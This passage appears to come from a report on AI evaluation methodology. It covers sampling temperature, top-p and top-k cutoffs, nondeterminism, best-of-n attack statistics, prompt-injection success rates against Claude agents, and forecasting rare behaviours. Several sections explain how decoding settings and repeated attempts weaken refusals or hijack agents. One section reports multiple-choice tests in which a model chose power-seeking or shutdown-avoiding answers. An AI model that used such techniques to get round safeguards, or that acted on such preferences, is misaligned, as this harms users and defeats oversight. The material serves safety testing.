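Seah and colleagues write that Model E "performed best around 0.85 and 1.0", but also that its performance declined above 0.85. These claims are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the two benchmarks peaked at different temperatures, but Seah and colleagues don't report whether they did. Model E was clearly worse at 1.15 than at 0.55, but it is uncertain where the decline began.

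The list of key findings also swaps the two models, with Model F declining and Model E largely unaffected. The statistical analysis and the tool-call counts both suggest that Model E declined, so the list is probably wrong.

#### Whether the cutoffs explain the difference

Seah and colleagues suggest that top-p and top-k made Model F less sensitive to temperature. Model F never had more than 64 tokens to choose from, however flat its probabilities became, while Model E could draw any token in its vocabulary. If tokens that make no sense in context have a combined 0.1% chance of being drawn at each step, an agent would draw at least one of them in 63% of 1,000-token outputs (1 − 0.999^1000). If a higher temperature triples that chance to 0.3%, the figure rises to 95%.

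The explanation is plausible, but the exercise didn't test it, and the two models differ in many ways besides their cutoffs. Running Model E at 1.15 with Model F's cutoffs would test it directly.

On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool calls that Model E made by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%. Seah and colleagues conclude that too much variety may reduce success. But failure may also explain some of the added variety, because failed runs last longer and so contain more tool calls, including more distinct ones. With the standard prompt, failed runs in the exercise averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28.

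The Cybench results are weak evidence on whether temperature matters. With the standard prompt at a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in about 10% of its Cybench runs and Model F in about 8%, so neither score could fall much.

#### Token limits and attempts

Model E often ran out of tokens on Cybench, but doubling its budget to 5 million tokens added almost no successes. It mostly repeated itself, restating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its runs. Model F usually gave up long before the limit. The teams used the logs to work out how both models would have done with smaller budgets, and found that the gains from extra tokens had mostly levelled off before 1 million. In the later tests, stronger models kept gaining well beyond that.

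Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the average success rate shrank over the first five runs per task and then leveled off, so running ten had little benefit. But on about half of the Intercode tasks, each agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single run would often give the wrong idea of whether it could do the task. They suggest that future tests consider pass@k.

### Agents that do worse at temperature 0

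In a larger study of software agents, a low temperature was the riskier choice for testing one model's capability, contrary to what Model E's results might suggest. The study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), ran three open-weight models on 500 software repair tasks, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature each model's developers suggest. The table gives the average share of tasks solved in one of the study's two harnesses.

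| Model | Suggested temperature | Solved at 0 | Solved at the suggested temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 22.3% | 23.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 35.4% | 34.9% |

DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training in software repair. At temperature 0 it scores slightly lower than Qwen3-32B, but at 1.0 it scores about ten points higher than Qwen3-32B does at either temperature. A tester who used only temperature 0 would conclude that the extra training had not helped. DeepSWE-preview also lost 11 points at temperature 0 in the other harness.

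Testers often set temperature to 0. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), a paper on a software repair agent, does this for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models to reduce randomness, and describes the setting as common for such agents. It leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini at their default temperature because OpenAI offers no temperature control for them. The comparison therefore mixes temperatures, which could explain some of the difference between models.

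### Whether higher temperature weakens refusals

The recent evidence on refusals comes from single requests to open-weight models without tools, so it may not apply to agents, which make many decisions in a run.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests to four small models five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. An automated judge labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The share of requests whose five answers did not all receive the same label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. But full compliance was least common at 1.0, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that answers at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request.

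Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the requests that seven models refused at temperature 0 and drew ten new answers to each at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 99% of its refusals at 1.0, 98% at 1.5 and 92% at 2.0. The average across the seven models at 2.0 was also about 92%, and the lowest for any model on any of the three sets of requests was 84%.

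Howard and colleagues count gibberish as a lost refusal, and some of the requests were harmless ones that the model had refused by mistake, so a lost refusal isn't always a harmful answer. But at temperature 2.0, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, got in ten tries at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

High temperature can also spoil a test by producing gibberish. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama with its usual top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of its answers were gibberish at a temperature of 1.5, and nearly all were at 2.0. They had to switch Llama to a different cutoff rule to get readable text. A tester who raised the temperature without checking the text could record gibberish as a safe answer.

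Up to about 1.0, temperature seems to affect the consistency of refusals more than their average rate, and the losses grow at higher temperatures. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off or used models without it, and Larsen doesn't state the reasoning setting for his models, so neither study shows whether models that reason first refuse more consistently.

### Why some cutoffs let through more unsafe answers

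The first few words of an answer often determine whether it is a refusal. Of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful requests at temperature 0, 87 began with the same words. Sampling cutoffs matter most at the start of an answer because they determine whether the model can begin any other way.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0 the model gives a 97% chance to a word that starts a refusal and a 3% chance to a word that starts an answer. The table shows the chance of drawing the word that starts an answer, assuming the software applies temperature before the cutoff.

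| Temperature | Top-k of 2 or more | Top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 15% | 15% |

Top-k always leaves the answering word available, while top-p removes it as long as the refusing word has at least 90% of the probability. At a temperature of 2.0, the refusing word's share falls to 85%, and the answering word becomes available again with its full 15%. With top-p, a model's refusals can therefore stay stable over a range of temperatures and then weaken suddenly, so a tester who gets the same result at 1.0 and 1.5 can't assume it will hold at 2.0.

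In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) searched for unsafe answers that Llama 3.1 8B could plausibly give to each of 128 harmful requests. With the model's default settings, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6, they found at least one for 24% of the requests. With top-k, they found at least one for more than 90% of the requests at each of the three values they used. They conclude that tests with top-p show how strongly a model prefers to refuse, while tests with top-k show whether any unsafe alternatives exist.

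These percentages are much higher than the rate of unsafe answers a user would see, because a request counts toward them even if the unsafe answer would turn up only about once in 10,000 tries. That standard is right for an attacker who can try thousands of times, but it would greatly exaggerate the risk from an ordinary customer who asks once.

Lin and colleagues also found 30 requests that seemed safe at the default settings but got an unsafe answer once the settings changed. This supports a hypothesis from 2023, when Huang, Gupta and colleagues suggested that safety training had fitted open models to their default settings. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, they reported that changing the decoding settings alone could make these models give many more unsafe answers. They tested models that are now several generations old, so the recent studies are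 a better guide to the size of the effect.

### What a test at temperature 0 misses

Researchers often choose temperature 0 to isolate the effect of another variable. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* to measure how ordinary system prompts, such as one that gives the model a personality, change its resistance to attacks. In one case, changing only the system prompt raised the attack success rate from 2% to 58%. They then varied the temperature and found that such shifts persisted, although the pattern differed between attacks. Temperature 0 was a sensible choice here because they were comparing two conditions and checked the comparison at other temperatures.

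Temperature 0 works badly for estimating how often customers will see a behavior, because the model follows only its most likely path. In the example with 97% and 3%, the model refuses every time at temperature 0. If 1,000 customers sent the same request at a temperature of 1.0 with no cutoff, about 30 would get a different opening. Temperature 0 can also overestimate how often a model misbehaves. If the most likely path contains the misbehavior, every run shows it, even though many customers would see nothing wrong.

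Lin and colleagues measured part of this gap on requests that attackers had reworded to get past safeguards. On one set, they found unsafe output from Llama 3.1 for 25% of the requests when they tested only the likeliest answer, and for 39% when they searched more widely. On another set, the figures for Qwen 3 were 13% and 47%.

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical deployments, and finds that one answer per request is enough when testing at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five answers in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and in 90.3% at 1.0. Each majority comes from answers at the same temperature, so the 98.7% shows only that a test at 0 is repeatable, and the model may still behave differently at 1.0. A majority also hides rare failures, since a request that the model refuses four times out of five counts as refused.

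### Why runs at temperature 0 still differ

Temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical either. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten repeats at temperature 0 in one harness. No agent had a smaller spread between repeats at 0 than at the suggested temperature. Devstral-2, which the researchers accessed through its maker's hosted service, also varied.

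The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, then 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Rounding gives the same error every time if the machine adds in the same order. But servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in a September 2025 blog post that this dependence on batch size is the main cause of differing answers at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* explains that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. A tester who sends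 the same prompt twice can therefore get different answers because the number of requests from other customers has changed.

The differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But one different token is enough to change what an agent does next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens. One run then planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file and failed the task. The other planned to look through the source code more broadly, searched a whole folder and solved it.

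Hardware also affects the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that running a model on four graphics processors instead of two generally increased the variation, and that storing numbers with higher precision largely removed it. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draws, and there are none at temperature 0. The same numerical differences may also affect runs at higher temperatures, because they shift the token probabilities, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out.

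Someone who runs an open-weight model can get identical runs by using software that gives the same result for every batch size, though it runs more slowly. A customer of a hosted model can't control the batches. Larsen ran his models on his own setup without such software. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Those answers were at most 512 tokens long, and an agent's run is usually far longer. Testers therefore need repeated runs at temperature 0, just as they do at any other temperature.

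### Which values to test

For a misbehavior test, the main runs should use the temperature, top-p and top-k of the deployed product. If the provider fixes these settings, the tester should record their values if they are published. Where users can raise the temperature, the tester should add a second set of runs at a higher value, ideally the highest that users can select, provided the text is still coherent. The tester should check a sample of these outputs for gibberish and report how much there was.

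For a capability test, the developer's suggested temperature is a good starting point. Seah and colleagues recommend quick sweeps on a few representative tasks to find each model's best settings before the full test. The sweep should include values on both sides of the suggested temperature, as the results for DeepSWE-preview and Model E show. A few tasks can reveal a loss as large as DeepSWE-preview's but not a difference of two or three points, so the tester shouldn't drop a temperature over a small gap. As with effort levels, a task solved at any temperature in the sweep counts as solved.

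An additional run at temperature 0 can help with finding bugs or comparing two prompts, but it can't replace runs at the deployed values.

Testers should report top-p and top-k along with the temperature, even when they use the defaults. The defaults that Lin and colleagues list for several open models differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B uses a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 with no top-k, while Gemma 3 4B uses a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. A reader therefore can't tell from "default sampling" which settings produced a result. If a provider doesn't disclose its values, the tester should write that they are unknown.

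## Counting attempts and estimating best-of-n success

An agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, even at temperature 0, so someone who can retry has a better chance of success than a single run suggests. The improvement depends on the number of attempts and on how much the chance of success varies between goals.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and no attempt affects the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two attempts both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $N$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance of that is

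$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 69 give 50%, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. Attackers who try 100 times will succeed once on average (100 × 1%), but some will succeed two or three times and 37% won't succeed at all.

The same formula gives pass@k for a capability test and attack success rate at N for a test of safeguards. It doesn't apply to retries within one run because they aren't independent.

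### Why an average rate is not enough

The formula applies to one goal with one value of $p$. Testers usually try many goals and publish the average success rate, which doesn't show how the successes are distributed across goals. The table shows the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once for three invented models, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How the 1% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
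|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of goals always succeed, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Rates spread as Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |

In the second row, extra attempts are useless, because the attacker reaches the easy goals at once and can never reach the others.

The third row uses a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies across goals. Two numbers, α and β, set the distribution's shape, and its average is α/(α+β), which here is 0.1/10, or 1%. More than half of the goals have a success chance below one in 10,000, while about one in forty has a chance above 10%. The attacker succeeds on the easy goals early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones and the overall success rate grows more slowly.

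To get the right answer, the tester has to apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Here ASR@N is the attack success rate within N attempts, $K$ is the number of goals and $p_i$ is the success chance for goal $i$. For a given average success chance, ASR@N is highest when every goal has the same chance. Putting the average into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit, as long as the attempts are independent.

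A company can use the average success rate to estimate the chance that at least one customer causes an incident. If 100 customers each pursue a goal picked at random from a large set, each has a 1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for all three models. But to find out whether a determined person can reach a particular goal, the company needs the rate for that goal.

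### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A tester who has at least $N$ runs per goal can estimate success at $N$ without assuming any distribution. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{N}}{\binom{n}{N}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $N$ runs picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. With two successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simple formula gives 67%. This method tends to underestimate because it uses a noisy estimate as the true rate.

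Attackers can often make far more attempts than testers can. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SABER, a method that predicts success at a large $N$ from a small test. The paper compares SABER with the obvious approach of measuring each goal's success rate in the small test and applying the best-of-n formula to it. That approach fails for goals with no successes in the test. If a goal succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail. The tester would then predict that the attacker never succeeds, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is above 99%.

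#### The assumptions and the estimator

SABER rests on three assumptions:

- A judge, usually another model, labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
- For any one goal, every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others.
- Across goals, these chances follow a Beta distribution.

The tester attacks each goal $n$ times, counts the successes, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most probable. This step treats zero successes in 100 attempts as a sign that the rate is probably low and doesn't assume that it is zero. Under the three assumptions, the exact success rate at $N$ is

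$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, the share of goals still unreached shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. SABER's best-performing version uses this fact to project forward from the success rate the tester has already measured:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

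where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimated value of α. In the third row of the table, 78% of goals remain unreached after 100 attempts and α is 0.1. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by $(100/1000)^{0.1}$, or 0.79, which leaves 62% unreached and gives a success rate of 38%. The exact figure is 37%.

Risk grows faster when α is higher. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 79% of the remaining goals unreached when α is 0.1, and 10% when α is 1. The paper says in one sentence that risk grows rapidly when α is small, which contradicts its formula.

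*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025, first released in December 2024) had already reported that attack success follows a curve close to a power law over many orders of magnitude of attempts. SABER offers an explanation, since a Beta distribution of success chances produces a power law.

#### How large the errors were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then used 100 of those attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

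SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for applying the formula to each measured rate. The 1.66 figure is the average of the 12 errors in the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 1.25. SABER's largest error was predicting 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case, it predicted from a test of 200 attempts that the attack would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of the requests, and the true number was 484. In the other two reported cases, it predicted 382 attempts where the true number was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

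The experiments also showed that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values imply that one method succeeded on about 27% of first attempts and another on about 15%. After 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%, so a developer who ranked them by a single attempt would have prepared for the one that was less effective over many attempts.

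#### Where the prediction could fail

The two models were easy targets, with success rates between 72% and 100% at 1,000 attempts. With a well-defended model, most goals might show no success in 100 attempts, and the estimate of α would then depend on the few that did. Feng and colleagues didn't test that case, where a tester most needs a prediction. They also used single requests with answers of at most 500 tokens, so the evidence doesn't extend to agents.

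The Beta distribution passed the statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues link the poor fits to borderline statistics or to too many requests with rates close to 0 or 1. The distribution also implies that every goal eventually succeeds, because no goal has a rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extended version in which some goals never succeed, so the curve levels off below 100%. But 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a goal that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

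The choice of judge can also change the measured success rate. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another. A judge's mistakes also accumulate with attempts. If it wrongly labels 0.1% of failures as successes, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false success on about 63% of the goals that the attacker never reached. When a goal has only one or two attempts labeled as successes, testers should therefore read those attempts.

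SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimating attack success is the more dangerous error in a safety test. According to Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, some attacks make success grow exponentially with the number of attempts instead of polynomially.

### Repeated attacks on agents

An agent reads emails, files and websites that other people wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. This is called prompt injection. If the agent follows the hidden instructions instead of its user's, the attacker has hijacked it.

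For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used an improved version of AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces with tools such as email and banking. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary job and planted an instruction to do something else, from emailing a stranger a harmless message to downloading and running a malicious program.

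On five of these planted tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every scenario had a 57% chance on each attempt, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them. In many of the remaining 20%, the agent must therefore have resisted far more reliably than the average suggests.

CAISI also warns against judging the risk by the average success rate across the five tasks. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and an attack that rarely works but steals a large amount of data may matter more than one that often gets the agent to send a harmless email.

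Developing a better attack can matter more than repeating an existing one. CAISI, working with UK testers, developed attacks aimed at the new model and raised the success rate from 11%, for the strongest existing attack, to 81%. A tester who only repeated the older attack might have concluded that the agent was fairly safe.

#### What system cards report

Anthropic now publishes prompt injection success rates after different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

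The last column of the table shows what the simple formula would give if every goal had the same rate.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured success | With equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | about 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | about 100% |
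| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rate is below the equal-rate figure in every row, as expected if some goals are harder than others. The two are fairly close at 10 or 15 attempts, but at 100 they differ by 36 points for Opus 4.5. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore enough for a rough estimate of the success rate for ten attempts, but not for 100.

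For Opus 4.5, a Beta distribution that matches the attack success rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. Perhaps about a third of the goals resisted every attack the attackers had, or later attempts repeated what had already failed, and three measurements aren't enough to tell which.

Safeguards outside the model lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1% at 200 attempts. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. An agent's resistance depends on what it is doing, so a single figure for Opus 4.6 would hide this difference.

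Other developers' models did worse on the Opus 5 benchmark. According to Schneier, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Two ways of counting an attack

Headline success rates can also measure different things. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment and adapted to the model. With new safeguards, 1.4% of all attacks succeeded. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 63% on the other benchmark, which is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

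If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, a 1.4% success rate means an average of 1.4 successes per environment. Those successes could all have come from a few weak environments, or the attacker could have succeeded about once in nearly every environment. The two cases would mean very different things to a customer, but they can produce the same success rate. Testers who allow repeated attempts should therefore publish both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of goals reached at least once.

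The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The two ways of counting therefore both give a success rate of zero, but the result covers only the attacks used and the number of attempts allowed.

Comparisons over time can also mislead when the number of attempts or the benchmark changes. The Opus 4.8 system card included results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while Schneier's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 stop at 15. Anthropic also assessed Claude Sonnet 5, released between those two models, partly on a new prompt-injection benchmark. The drop from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore reflects fewer attempts and a different test as well as a better model. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sound because it uses one benchmark and the same numbers of attempts.

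### Rare behavior in a model used millions of times

Ordinary use produces repeated attempts even without an attacker. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of a million, a test of 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of catching it. A product that handles a million runs a day would have a 63% chance of at least one incident each day and would average about seven incidents a week.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to predict rare model behaviors in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the chance that each query produces a behavior, whereas an ordinary test records whether it did. That chance can be small but above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chances, so they study how the highest chance rises as the number of queries grows.

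Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the worst chance to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues find that, for large $n$, it approximately follows

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-d}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test and then extend the curve.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behavior once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Those chances are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 would have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. None of the 1,000 test queries would have looked dangerous, but someone who found the worst of the 100,000 would need only about 60 tries on average to produce the behavior.

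In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to give particular harmful answers about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. Their method underestimated the worst query's chance of producing a harmful answer 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time.

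They also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behavior when each runs once. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to distinguish one incident a month from ten. The chance of at least one incident could be high even when no single query was likely to cause one, because many small chances add up.

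A second experiment came closer to testing for misbehavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 system prompts, and some of the answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the bad answer's probability under the worst prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 for questions where no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

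#### What the forecasts don't cover

The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Predicting results for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by six, and nobody could check such a forecast before release. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but customers find new uses and attackers adapt.

Applying the method to agents would be expensive. In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the chance of a particular answer from token probabilities, without running the model repeatedly. An agent can cause the same harm through many different sequences of actions, so the tester would have to estimate the chance from repeated runs. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost about $1 million at $10 per run, the average cost of AISI's longest hacking runs. Jones and colleagues suggest spending less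 on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, which would also help with agents.

Later work has tried to measure rare events with fewer runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that the chance of a harmful answer changes when someone rewords a query without changing its meaning. A tester can therefore learn little from an estimate for one query, but can use estimates over many queries to approximate the risk on untried ones. A tester with a fixed number of runs should spread them over many tasks and wordings before repeating any of them hundreds of times.

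OpenAI simulates real use to estimate how common a behavior will be after release, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that these estimates become imprecise when the behavior is rare enough. For the worst outcomes, a company may therefore need to combine forecasts with tests that deliberately search for the behavior. However, Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find behavior too rare to occur in practice.

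### When extra attempts help an attacker

Best-of-n scoring counts only the attacker's best attempt, and critics can object that this exaggerates the danger. Whether that objection is fair depends on what the attacker can see and on the consequences of each failed attempt.

#### Recognizing a success

Extra attempts help mainly when the attacker can tell which one worked, as an intruder in a network can. If one answer in 100 is right and the attacker has to pick one at random, the chance of success is still 1%.

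An attacker who hijacks an agent to steal a file can tell whether the attempt worked, because the file either arrives or doesn't. Ordinary customers often can too. In a submission on the security of AI agents, Princeton researchers give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. A customer who is refused can ask again.

An imperfect check also helps. Suppose an attacker has 100 answers, one of them right, and a checking program that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The program would accept about six answers on average, and picking one of those at random would raise the attacker's chance of success from 1% to about 15%. If testing an answer is easy and safe, the attacker could try all six and would usually succeed.

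The objection doesn't apply to accidents, because an agent that deletes a customer's files does damage whether or not anyone wanted it to.

#### Failures that cost something

Monitoring and account limits can end a series of attempts, as described earlier, and a failed attempt can also crash the target. Tests that reset the simulated network before each run leave out these effects.

The formula can include detection. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack. The attacker can then continue after an attempt with probability $r = (1-p)(1-d)$, and the chance of succeeding within $N$ attempts is

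$$p\,\frac{1-r^N}{1-r}$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 1% and each failure is detected and ends the attack with probability $d$ = 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 32%, about half of the 63% without detection. If 10% of failures end the attack, the chance falls to 9%, and further attempts add almost nothing. Monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the risk without changing the model.

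Some attackers without open weights can also avoid detection. Someone attacking a company's network can practice on a copy first, although the real attack may still raise an alarm. Prompt injection can also take little effort, since an attacker can put one hidden instruction on a website that 10,000 agents visit. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 20 of those agents would follow it, and the attacker wouldn't need to care which ones. CAISI recommends testing repeated attempts where an attacker can make them, and notes that they matter most when they take few resources.

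A fair report therefore gives the success rate at several values of $N$, including 1, and states what the attacker would lose with each failure. Readers can then choose the number of attempts that their own monitoring would allow. The report should also include the damage from failed attempts, since an attack that fails to steal a database but shuts down a hospital's computers has still harmed the hospital.

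#### Attempts that affect one another

The formulas assume that attempts on the same goal are independent. If they aren't, the formulas can predict too much or too little success. They predict too much when repeating one prompt at temperature 0 produces nearly the same run each time, because ten attempts could then be little better than one. They also predict too much when a provider fixes a weakness after the first successes.

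An attacker who learns from failure does better than the formulas predict. VentureBeat reports that the security company Promptfoo got past GPT-5.2's safeguards 4.3% of the time in its baseline test and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns, where each message can build on the answers before it. Those conversations aren't separate attempts in the best-of-n sense, but real attackers can also use what they learn from one attempt in the next.

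It is best to measure best-of-$N$ success directly up to the largest $N$ the budget allows, and to use formulas only beyond that point. A tester can start each attempt from a fresh environment and vary the wording as an attacker would. When a goal has several successes, the logs should show them spread evenly over the sequence of attempts. If they cluster toward the end, something is carrying over between attempts, and the formulas will probably underestimate best-of-$N$ success.

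Even a very large number of failed attempts is evidence only about the kind of attack that was tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but wrote that these failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

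## Telling a real effect of a setting from chance

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 of 100 runs at low effort and in 10 of 100 at high effort. The rate doubled, but a gap at least this wide would appear in about 23% of such comparisons even if effort made no difference. The tester can't conclude that effort matters or that it doesn't. To avoid this, the tester has to work out beforehand how many runs the comparison needs.

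### Designing the sweep

A settings sweep changes one setting and holds everything else fixed. Four rules keep it honest.

1. Use the same tasks at every value of the setting, with the same number of runs, so that a harder set of tasks can't look like an effect.
2. Fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who checks the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the gap looks significant, will report an effect that doesn't exist about 14% of the time instead of 5%.
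3. Write down which values to compare, what counts as misbehavior and how to count crashed runs.
4. Run all the values in the same days and in random order, so that a change at the provider affects them all.

Holding everything else fixed means fixing more than the settings in this report. Singapore AISI's *a pilot testing exercise from the international network of ai safety institutes* lists small differences that may change a result, including the benchmark version, the model version, the hosting or hardware, and the model's quantization (how coarsely its numbers are rounded).

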